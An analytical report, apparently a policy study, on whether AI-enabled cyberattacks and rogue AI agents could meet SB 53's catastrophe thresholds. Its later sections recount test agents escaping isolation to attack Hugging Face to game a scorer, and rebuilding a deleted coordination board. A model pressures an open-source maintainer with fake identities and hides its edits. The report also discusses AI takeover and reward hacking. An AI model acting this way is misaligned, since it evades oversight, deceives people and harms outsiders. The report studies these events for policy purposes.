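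The 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) was almost the reverse. It stopped production for more than a month, affected more than 5,000 organizations and cost the British economy about £1.9 billion ($2.5 billion), according to *Jaguar cyberattack the UK's most expensive to date* (Hallam, 2025). The estimate is from the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a nonprofit funded by the insurance industry. It includes lost business at JLR and its suppliers, incident response and the cost of rebuilding computer systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss*. The "vast majority" was lost manufacturing output. Plant Services' *Cyberattack monitoring group estimates Jaguar hack cost UK $2.5 billion* (2025) notes that the center used public data rather than JLR's own records.

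JLR's accounts support that breakdown. Quarterly revenue fell 24 percent to £4.9 billion, though JLR (2025) attributed part of the fall to the planned end of older models. The Record's *Cyberattack leaves Jaguar Land Rover short of £680 million* reports a £485 million loss for the quarter plus separate cyber-related costs, about £680 million in total. The separate costs were therefore about £195 million, or roughly $260 million. Whether lost business counts under SB 53 is an open question. If a court excluded it, the most expensive cyberattack in British history might reach only about a quarter of the threshold.

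An accident gives the best measure of how many organizations depend on the same software. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's count. That was less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but airlines, banks and hospitals were among the users. Parametrix, a firm that models outages for insurers, estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft. Unlike an attacker, CrowdStrike withdrew the update within two hours and helped its customers recover.

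| Event | Estimated cost | What the estimate mostly counts | Over $1 billion without lost business? |
|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, 2017 | $4 billion | Disruption and clean-up, not separated | Unclear |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Over $10 billion | Lost sales and clean-up, not separated | Probably |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | $3.09 billion | Response costs | Probably |
| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 (accident) | $5.4 billion | Disruption at large US companies | Doubtful |
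| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | $2.5 billion | Lost production | Probably not |

Yearly cybercrime totals are much larger but have little bearing on the threshold. The White House's Council of Economic Advisers estimated that malicious cyber activity cost the US between $57 billion and $109 billion in 2016. Most of that came from many separate thefts and break-ins, whereas SB 53's threshold applies to damage from a single incident.

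### Ransomware and patient deaths

Ransomware can kill hospital patients by delaying their care. Staff lose access to records and test results, ambulances go elsewhere, and operations are postponed. *Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023) compared US hospitals hit by ransomware with hospitals that were not. Normally, about 3 in 100 hospitalized patients on Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for people over 65, die in the hospital. During an attack, about 4 in 100 die. The paper estimated that attacks from 2016 to 2021 killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients.

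That range covers six years of attacks, so a typical attack fell far below the threshold. It also leaves out patients with other insurance, and people who died because an ambulance took them to a more distant hospital. Since the estimate is statistical, it cannot identify which patients would otherwise have lived.

Individual cases show how hard it is to establish that a cyberattack caused a death. In 2020 a woman died after ransomware at a hospital in Düsseldorf diverted her ambulance to another city. German prosecutors dropped the homicide inquiry because they could not show that the delay had killed her. In June 2024 an attack on Synnovis, which runs blood tests for London hospitals, led to the postponement of thousands of appointments and procedures. A hospital trust later confirmed that a long wait for a test result had contributed to one patient's death. WannaCry disrupted much of England's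 health service in 2017, but *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur et al., 2019) found no significant rise in deaths.

No attack has a confirmed death toll above 50, likely for several reasons. Most hospital patients can survive some delay, staff switch to paper, and neighboring hospitals take emergencies. Ransomware gangs want payment, and killing many people would bring much more police attention. An attack would also have to be very large. At one extra death per 100 patients, causing more than 50 deaths would require affecting more than 5,000 patients already in the hospital, roughly the number in ten very large hospitals.

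In May 2024, ransomware disabled the electronic records of Ascension, a chain with about 140 US hospitals, for weeks. If deaths rose there as much as they did in the hospitals McGlave and colleagues studied, the attack could have killed more than 50 people without anyone being able to tell which deaths it caused. No published study appears to have tested this, and the increase may not apply to Ascension because the study covered mostly older patients at other hospitals. A developer assessing its model for catastrophic risk should still take the possibility seriously, since SB 53 counts serious injuries as well as deaths.

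A long power failure could kill more people than a cyberattack on a hospital. More than four million homes and businesses in Texas lost power during a winter storm in February 2021, and the state counted 246 deaths from the storm, most of them from cold. No cyberattack has caused an outage like that. Hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, but engineers restored it within hours by operating equipment manually.

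### Claude Mythos Preview and the speed of finding flaws

The first premise has the strongest evidence. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model it had decided not to release publicly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within a few weeks the model found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers had not known about, including at least one in each major operating system and web browser. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times. The model found nearly all of these flaws without human guidance and often worked out how to exploit them.

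The UK government's AI Security Institute independently tested Claude Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports the largest gains in simulated attacks that take many steps. The model solved 73 percent of expert-level hacking puzzles, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. The institute noted that two years earlier the best models could barely complete beginners' tasks.

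The AI Security Institute reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview later completed both of the institute's simulated company networks. It succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts on the first and 3 of 10 on the second, which no model had completed before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the first in 3 of 10 attempts. At a 30 percent success rate, an attacker who can try five times has an 83 percent chance of succeeding at least once. But the simulated networks were small, nobody was defending them, and the models started from inside. Against a real company, each failed attempt could alert the security team.

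The institute has also kept revising its estimate of how fast these skills improve. In November 2025 it thought cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 every 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Those rates amount to nearly threefold and almost sixfold growth per year, respectively. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, though the institute could not tell whether that was a lasting change or a single jump.

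Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of the largest banks on the day of the announcement. They wanted the banks to prepare for Mythos and similar models. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out". The Bank of Canada met with the country's major lenders that week, and the Bank of England planned a similar meeting. In June the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published a letter to Bessent about protecting the financial sector from AI-enabled attacks.

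Carpenter and colleagues write that the announcement also led other major AI companies to tighten restrictions on their own models. The reaction shows that officials considered the danger foreseeable, which matters under SB 53. It is weaker evidence of a danger to banks, because none of Anthropic's published examples specifically involved a financial institution, as Bloomberg noted.

### How attackers have used AI so far

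Anthropic described a large AI-run operation before Mythos existed, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In September 2025 the company detected a group using its Claude Code tool against roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group, which Anthropic believes worked for the Chinese state, got into a handful of them.

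Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps. The group mostly used ordinary, freely available security software, so its advantage came from speed and coordination. The model sometimes made up findings, reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a discovery, so the attackers had to check its results.

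The campaign is good evidence that attackers can use AI to run real intrusions, but its purpose was espionage, and Anthropic reported no damage near the statutory thresholds. The group was also well funded and might have managed similar break-ins with more staff instead of AI.

Less capable attackers soon worked in the same way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The company found the same pattern among every type of attacker it investigated, from intelligence services to lone individuals. People still chose the targets and reviewed what the models had stolen. In one case, criminals broke into a software supplier and then took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In another, thousands of organizations lost data through a single supplier.

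In a separate analysis of 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity, Anthropic concluded that the most dangerous attackers now differed from the rest in how well they coordinated AI tools rather than in technical skill.

All of this evidence comes from one company, Anthropic, which sees only the misuse of its own models and chooses which cases to publish. It describes the cases in its September report as unusually notable, so they are not evidence of how common such attacks are. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in appearing capable and vigilant, but it has published embarrassing findings too, such as weeks of criminal use through a stolen customer account.

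None of the cyber operations in the September report used Mythos or Fable, Anthropic's most capable models. The second premise therefore holds for the models of 2025 and early 2026, but the published cases do not show that it holds for the kind of model that alarmed the banks.

That may not last, because anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) that these models trail the best closed ones by six to seven months. At that pace, open-weight models would match Mythos Preview's cyber abilities in October or November 2026. The gap is an average, so particular skills could arrive earlier or later, and finding flaws at scale also takes a lot of computing power. Still, the estimate suggests that withholding a model gives defenders months rather than years to prepare.

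### Whether defenders can keep up

Software makers recorded more flaws in 2026 than in any earlier year. The total passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than double the figure for all of 2025, according to Clubic (2026), in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any previous full year, according to Krebs on Security (2026), in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*.

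These counts alone do not show that attackers are winning, since a recorded flaw is one that somebody has reported and can now fix. According to VulnCheck, the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 percent. If that share has held steady while the total has doubled, the number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled too. At 1.4 percent, a total of 100,000 flaws includes 1,400 that are exploited, while a total less than half as large includes under 700.

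Defenders have several advantages. A software maker can search its own code for flaws before selling it, and one repair can protect every customer who installs it. An attacker who has spent months preparing to use a flaw loses that work when the flaw is fixed. Over time, models may also write new software with fewer flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview first to companies that make or protect widely used software, including Microsoft, Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations. It offered them up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to groups that secure open-source software. In October 2026 it gave more security professionals access to its strongest models.

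However, finding a flaw is now much faster than fixing it. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes VulnCheck's critical review of Anthropic's public list of flaws. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. By that count, only about 4 percent had a fix, although the list may not yet show every fix. Volunteers maintain much of the affected software, and they have to check each report, write a repair and make sure it breaks nothing else.

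A security fix helps only those who install it. WannaCry spread two months after Microsoft published the fix. Hospitals and factories, where a failure can hurt people, are often slow to update because they cannot easily switch off their machines, and some old equipment no longer gets updates.

AI can speed up both attackers and defenders and still leave defenders worse off. Suppose, with invented figures, that attackers need 30 days to start using a newly announced flaw and a typical company needs 45 days to install the fix. The company is exposed for 15 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 2 days and the company's to 20, the company is exposed for 18 days, even though it installs the fix more than twice as fast. It would have to install fixes within 17 days to be as safe as before. Large technology companies can probably manage that, but a small hospital may not.

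Detection is changing in a similar way. Anthropic described Russian-speaking spies whose AI tools automatically rebuilt their malicious software whenever security products recognized it. Defenders had relied on detection to make attacks slow and expensive. Defenders also use AI, and Anthropic's investigators used Claude to go through the evidence from the 2025 espionage campaign. The third premise seems likely to hold for poorly funded organizations over the next few years, but it is much less certain for companies that make widely used software.

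### How many victims could fail together

SB 53's threshold applies to a single incident, and more frequent attacks are not necessarily larger. Insurance modelers made this distinction in 2025, before Mythos, according to Actuarial Review's *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink*. They expected AI to make cyberattacks more frequent and more severe, but did not think it created a new single point of failure, meaning a shared technology whose breakdown would stop many companies at once. Matthew Berninger, an analyst at the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, added that the difference could shrink if an attacker went from 10 attacks a week to 100.

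The number of attacks matters because losses vary so much from one attack to another. Suppose one serious attack in 2,000 does more than $1 billion of damage. On average, 1,000 serious attacks a year would then cause one loss of that size every two years, and 10,000 would cause five a year. This assumes the extra attacks hit the same mix of targets. If most of them hit small firms with weak defenses, the number of very large losses would rise much less.

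Companies already rely on the same technologies, with or without AI. The Council of Economic Advisers warned that they therefore have the same vulnerabilities, which makes their losses correlated. Mythos Preview found such shared vulnerabilities in the operating systems and browsers that nearly everyone uses.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), from the nonprofit SaferAI, tries to estimate the added risk from AI by dividing nine attack scenarios into stages. For each scenario, it estimates essentially the same factors as the pathway formula. Experts judged how these factors would change if a model reached a given score on two tests of hacking skill, and language models playing the part of experts supplied further estimates. The researchers then ran many random simulations to combine the uncertainties.

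The results showed that AI raised the risk across the scenarios, in some mainly by making attacks more likely to work and in others by letting attackers reach more targets. The method is weakest where it links test scores to real attacks. The laboratory trials in biology showed how badly experts can misjudge that kind of link, and simulated experts may make the same errors. The scenarios also do not give the probability that a single incident will pass SB 53's threshold.

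Insurers' scenarios estimate the size of a disaster but not AI's share of the risk. *Business Blackout* (2015), by the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge, describes a scenario in which malicious software damages electricity generators in the northeastern United States. *Cloud Down* (2018), by Lloyd's and the modeling firm AIR, examines the failure of a cloud computing provider. The Treasury's 2026 exercise combined a cloud failure with a physical attack on data centers.

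| Scenario | Main assumptions | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
| Grid failure, 2015 | 50 generators damaged; 93 million people without power, some for weeks | $243 billion to the economy, and over $1 trillion in the most extreme version |
| Cloud failure, 2018 | One of the three largest providers offline in the US for three to six days | $6.9 billion to $14.7 billion in total, of which $1.5 billion to $2.8 billion insured |
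| Cloud failure with a bombing, 2026 | All services back within a week; eleven data centers damaged | $14.6 billion insured, including $12.9 billion from cyber policies |

The two cloud estimates differ partly because companies now buy more cyber insurance and depend more on the cloud. The Treasury's figure is also too high for the failure of any one provider, since each insurer had to assume the failure that would cost it the most. All three totals are far above $1 billion, but most of each is lost business. Only the grid scenario has an obvious route to more than 50 deaths. The 2015 study projected that deaths would rise as health and safety systems failed, but it also described the attack as improbable, and Ukraine's quick recovery in 2015 is a reason to doubt that a power cut would usually last for weeks.

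Some researchers think cyber losses have a natural limit. Actuarial Review cites the academic Tom Johansmeyer, who argues that cyber damage is often reversible because a company can restore its files from a copy, unlike a burned building. This is a good reason to expect most attacks to end within days or weeks. But JLR still lost more than a month of production, and the argument does not apply to ruined generators or to patients who die before systems are restored.

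The fourth premise is well supported for financial losses, because accidents and attacks that didn't involve AI have already disrupted many victims at once. For deaths, it rests on scenarios and on statistical estimates from hospitals. No published estimate appears to attribute a loss of more than $1 billion to an attack that depended on AI.

### Whether the law covers these attacks

Most of these scenarios probably fall outside SB 53, because people direct the attacks and the act, as AGORA reproduces it, covers cyberattacks only when there is "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The officials who met the banks in April 2026 were worried about attacks directed by people. Bloomberg described Mythos as able to find and exploit flaws "when directed by a user to do so".

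The 2025 espionage campaign is the best real case for testing the phrase. In one sequence that Anthropic describes, the model worked for one to four hours, and then a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. In another, the model went through a stolen database for two to six hours, and then a person spent five to twenty minutes deciding what to keep.

The campaign seems to fall outside the definition, despite those proportions and Anthropic's description of an attack "largely executed without human intervention at scale". The same document describes the humans as having "strategic supervisory roles", and they could have stopped the attack at each approval. The statute excludes an attack if there was meaningful oversight, intervention or supervision, so any one of the three is enough.

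The legislature's findings would give a court some support for a broader reading. They list "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" among the catastrophic risks, without any condition about human direction, as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025). But findings cannot easily override a definition, and legislators removed "or assist in" from the cyberattack clause between July and September 2025, which suggests they meant to exclude attacks in which the model only helps.

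The July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act partly fills the gap because it also lists help with a "cyber weapon", whether or not a person directs the attack. But the US House of Representatives text does not define "cyber weapon" or "cyberattack", and the ordinary meaning of "weapon" fits some attacks much better than others.

| Case | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A model chooses a target and attacks it with nobody overseeing it | Listed | Listed |
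| A model writes new destructive software, which a person releases | Probably not listed | Probably listed, if the help is not publicly available |
| People choose the targets and approve the main steps, and the model uses common security software | Probably not listed | Unclear |
| A model helps a person search a company's files after a break-in | Not listed | Probably not listed |

Destructive software like NotPetya is the clearest example of a cyber weapon. A working exploit for an unknown flaw could be one too, but security researchers also write such exploits to prove that a flaw is real. The 2025 campaign is harder to classify because the attackers' tools were already public and the model contributed by running them quickly. A court might decide that no new weapon existed, or it might treat the whole automated system as the weapon, in which case the model's help in building it could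 count.

The bill's requirement that the help be "not publicly available" could also make the coverage temporary, because other AI models may count as a public source. The clause might cover a hacking skill while only a few companies' models have it, then stop covering it six or seven months later, once downloadable models have it too.

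## AI systems that act without human direction or escape control

SB 53 covers cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits unsupervised, as well as models that evade control, but it mostly excludes cyberattacks that people direct. Until recently, the evidence for both kinds of model behavior came mainly from staged tests. In July 2026, AI agents (models connected to tools that can work through many steps on their own) attacked real people and organizations without being told to, in two widely reported incidents.

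### Three cases that the laws partly merge

People use "rogue AI" and "loss of control" for at least three different situations.

A model can choose criminal means to carry out a task that a user assigned. For example, an agent told to raise money for a business might steal the money.

A model can also pursue goals of its own against its developer's wishes. It might hide an ability during testing so that the developer doesn't remove it. Because its goals are wrong, such a model could misbehave even on an easy task that gives it no reason to cheat.

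The most serious case is a model that people can no longer stop even if they know what it is doing, for instance because copies are running on computers they can't reach. This could happen even if the model has no goal of its own, since it could be carrying out an old instruction.

SB 53 does not mention motive, so its clauses fit these cases only roughly.

| Case | Listed conduct that fits | What the clause misses |
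|---|---|---|
| Assigned task, criminal means | Cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight | Other crimes, such as arson, and crimes that a person supervises |
| Ends of its own | None directly; the model must also evade control or commit a listed crime | Perhaps a model that quietly does bad work while staying where its developer put it |
| Nobody can stop it | Evading the control of the developer or user | People who hand over control willingly and cannot take it back |

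The clause on evading control applies even if a model escapes for only an hour. It would not apply if a government gave AI systems so many decisions that it could no longer function without them, because the systems would not have evaded anyone. The International AI Safety Report of January 2025 does count that situation as a passive form of loss of control.

Theft could pass the damage threshold in a single incident more easily than the other crimes on the list. In February 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, and the FBI blamed North Korea. People ran that operation, but a model that did the same thing unsupervised would probably meet both the conduct test and the damage test, because stolen funds can count as lost property. A model would need some physical means of hurting more than 50 people to pass the threshold through murder or assault.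 No published case appears to involve a very large theft, or a killing, that a model carried out on its own initiative.

For any of the three cases to end in a statutory catastrophe, five things have to be true:

1. The system is capable of doing serious harm without human help.
2. It is disposed to act this way in circumstances that really arise.
3. It has the opportunity, meaning access, computing power and time.
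4. People fail to stop it in time.
5. The harm passes the legal threshold.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems so hard that its makers thought a few might be impossible. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks to measure the most they could do.

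OpenAI meant its models to work in isolation from the internet, but they escaped and broke into Hugging Face. The main attack began around July 8 and peaked between July 11 and 13, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion and disclosed it on July 16. The next day OpenAI, as an ordinary customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On July 20 OpenAI found evidence that its agents were the attackers, and it said so publicly on July 21.

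OpenAI asked the research organizations METR and Redwood Research to study what the agents had done. They found that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat, sending some 70,000 messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The prototype accounted for most of this activity. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) attributes roughly 5 percent of it to GPT-5.6 Sol.

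The investigators concluded that the hundreds of agents involved attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI had initially reported that the agents were looking for the test's solutions. According to the investigators, the agents already had a way to produce answers to any problem, but thought the scorer might reject answers obtained by cheating. Greenblatt adds that the agents were mistaken about this.

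The harm was limited, and the published accounts mention no injuries. The agents gained access to Hugging Face's internal systems and data, and to four accounts on four other services. Hugging Face counted 17,600 actions, most of which failed. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's report, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Whenever the agent issued a destructive command to the company's cloud systems, it used a setting that only simulates the result.

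OpenAI concluded that its monitoring had been inadequate and that some early signals could have led to a faster response. It also found that agents behaved worst when they had a task that might be impossible and a lot of time to spend on it. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93 percent came from the hardest 22 percent of tasks. OpenAI has since deactivated the prototype and tightened its monitoring.

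The outside investigation supports a milder reading in one respect. Although the agents worked hard to mislead the automated scorer, Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. However, the investigators examined little beyond the week of July 7 to 13, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded the quality of the company's safeguards and of its own investigation from their review.

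Disclosures at a security conference in August showed that the agents had been sharing exploits and assignments on a message board for weeks before the attack, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. OpenAI deleted the board and rebuilt the system behind it, but the agents created another and resumed working together.

### The UK test of Claude Mythos 5

The second incident happened at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, between July 25 and 28, agents took 19 actions against real people and organizations outside the exercise. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

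In the worst incident, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source software project. It researched the project's volunteer maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI noticed unusual network traffic on July 28 and ended every run within an hour of the alert. It has found no resulting real-world harm.

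AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so Mythos 5 did not escape from anything. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. It set up some runs incorrectly, which led the model to treat the exercise as unsolvable within the rules. But in other runs Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise even though it had what it needed to solve it properly, so the setup mistakes explain only part of its behavior.

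*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) weakens the defense that the model thought the people were part of the simulation. The researchers replayed the exercise in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often did think this, but for reasons that did not hold up. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. AISI (2026) reports that telling the model its target was a real and unrelated person did not make attacks less common. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

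Anthropic's judgment of its models became harsher over these months. On July 30 it disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations during other tests, which a contractor had mistakenly connected to the internet. According to Forkast, the company described those cases as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (whether a model reliably acts as its developer intends). By the end of August it was placing more blame on the models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes both sets of incidents to poor operational security, but also to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) reports that in October, after its own study of the AISI case, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had shown severe overreach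 and dishonesty.

### How Congress reacted

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the quickest response, the AI Kill Switch Act, on July 23, two days after OpenAI accepted responsibility. It would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it. The sponsors cited the Hugging Face break-in as an example of the danger.

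The bill's reporting thresholds are much lower than SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe. According to the DeepLearning.AI article *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a developer would have to report an event that killed 10 people or did $100 million in damage. It would also have to report some events that harmed nobody, such as a model hiding its actions from monitoring. But the duty would apply only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Both July incidents began in structured tests, so the bill might not have required OpenAI to report the attack that the bill's sponsors cite. This gap may exist because the draft dates from July 13, before anyone had disclosed the attack.

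Lieu said on August 6 that the AISI findings made it more urgent to pass the bill that year. In September Senator Josh Hawley told OpenAI that a Senate subcommittee planned to investigate its role in the attack. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that he sent 16 questions and called the company's conduct "reckless". Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a closed briefing with speakers including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators. Sanders also prepared a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development, and some House Democrats began planning an AI select committee with subpoena power.

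The incidents were one cause of this activity. LaCasse reports that the main cause of the Senate talks among Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher. Coxon had warned that a race to build self-improving models could end in human extinction.

### How close the incidents came to a catastrophe

Both incidents involved conduct that SB 53 lists, or something close to it, but neither came anywhere near the required harm.

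| Part of the definition | Break-in at Hugging Face | UK test of Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight | Very likely, since OpenAI did not know about it | Probably, since nobody was watching the runs live |
| Evading control | Yes | Unclear, since the model had permission to use the internet but exceeded the task |
| More than 50 people killed or seriously injured | No injuries reported | No harm found |
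| More than $1 billion in damage | Nothing close to it reported | No harm found |

However, the legal definition describes a risk, so it also matters whether similar conduct could do far more damage in the future. People who have studied the same incidents disagree about this.

Agents from several developers repeatedly chose routes that nobody had authorized. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI, told Scientific American that these incidents deserve to be taken "extremely seriously". He infers that such behavior must be hard to prevent, because the companies have enormous financial incentives to prevent it. Cotra, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" and added that it might be the last one.

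Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, is more worried about people who deliberately give capable agents the tools to do harm. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she said. Talk of AI "going rogue" can obscure the human decisions that made the incidents possible. Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, pointed out that the incidents involved different failures, but in his view nobody was monitoring the tests in any of them.

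Mitchell is right that the setting matters. These were hacking tests with the safeguards off, and an agent doing a company's accounts has less reason to break into anything. But OpenAI did not ask its agents to attack Hugging Face, and AISI did not ask Mythos 5 to deceive a volunteer. An instruction to hack one target does not explain why an agent chose a different one.

The incidents therefore provide good evidence for the first four premises on a small scale. The models had the skill and used it, they found or received the opportunity, and at Hugging Face nobody stopped them for days. The incidents provide almost no evidence for the fifth premise. Some of the steps resemble those in very costly attacks such as NotPetya, which also spread through one supplier's software. But NotPetya's makers intended to cause destruction, whereas the agents were pursuing a test score and destruction would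 not have helped them get it. A model with an equally narrow goal could still cause great damage as a side effect, for example by disabling a hospital system that was in its way. Carreira's observation about simulated commands counts somewhat against this, though it concerns a single attack.

### The warning of an AI takeover

Some researchers fear a loss of control that would do harm far beyond the legal threshold. Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI models on human ratings and had recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He began by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", according to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026). He meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone who tried to stop them, including the president, would be as powerless as a private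 citizen trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die.

Christiano has attached rough numbers to this, and they refer to different things:

- If development continues as fast as possible, a takeover within three years is "something like a coin flip", as Wells quotes him.
- The risk for the next year is about 10 percent, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.
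- Without any slowdown, there is a one-in-three chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year, according to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*.

The last figure concerns only the AI's capability. If a takeover within the year requires such a system, the figures together imply that Christiano gives it roughly a 30 percent chance of taking over if it arrives. They also imply that the risk grows, since 10 percent in the first year and 50 percent over three years leaves about 25 percent for each of the other two. He gave the estimates on different occasions and in round numbers, so they can't support much more arithmetic.

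In January 2025, the International AI Safety Report found broad agreement that the models of the time lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control. Some experts considered such an outcome implausible, some thought it likely, and others saw a modest probability that deserved attention because the harm would be so severe. Part of the first finding is now out of date, since models acted outside their developer's control for days in the 2026 incidents, but those incidents did not settle the disagreement about how likely a future loss of control is.

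The most developed alternative to Christiano's view comes from the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published the same month, they accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but they expect the speed of its effects to depend on how quickly people and organizations change. The two sides disagree to some extent on each of the five premises.

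Christiano argues that even a system trained entirely inside a data center could become so capable that people would have very little chance of competing with it. Kapoor and his co-authors see a growing gap between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and what it can do on open-ended ones. Hacking is largely checkable, because it is clear whether a program has gotten into a system. Overpowering a government would also take political judgment, physical resources and the cooperation or defeat of many people. The evidence from July is strongest on checkable tasks, where the skeptics would expect AI to do well. Mythos 5 failed at a more open-ended task, persuading a wary volunteer, although one failure by one model shows little about its successors.

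The argument that AI systems could develop dangerous dispositions starts with how developers train them. People or programs grade a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Hinton and Christiano argue this rewards a model for scoring well, not for helping. As models improve, they find more ways to game the grading. The agents that attacked Hugging Face to fool a scorer closely fit this account. A system that pursues its score might eventually gain from controlling whoever sets the score, including people who could switch it off.

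That last step is the least certain. Mitchell notes that machine-learning systems have long found unintended shortcuts, known as reward hacks, and that nearly all of them have been harmless. Hobbhahn himself says the science is too immature to show whether the behavior is inevitable. AISI found that newer Claude models attacked less often in the replayed exercise, which is some evidence that training can reduce the behavior. But those models' outputs also mentioned being in a test more often, so some of the improvement may depend on the models detecting a test and may disappear in ordinary use.

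*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that a system would have to prove itself reliable in minor roles long before anyone gave it power over important decisions. This skeptical argument is strong for most of the economy, and banks and hospitals do tend to work this way. AI companies are an exception because they run their newest and least understood models internally, often with a great deal of computing power. OpenAI's prototype had the opportunity to cause harm before any customer had seen it, and it got into Hugging Face without permission. Slow adoption elsewhere therefore provides little protection against an accident that starts inside a developer.

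Hinton's main argument is about whether people could stop such a system. He compares humans supervising a superintelligent system to a five-year-old supervising a tough adult, and says nature offers few examples of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one. Martin would answer that the July tests lacked even basic monitoring, so they are better evidence of careless supervision than of the limits of supervision. The record partly supports him. AISI ended its runs within an hour of the alert, and OpenAI deactivated its prototype once it understood what had happened. No published incident involves a system that people knew about and tried but failed to shut down completely, though the agents that rebuilt their message board came closest.

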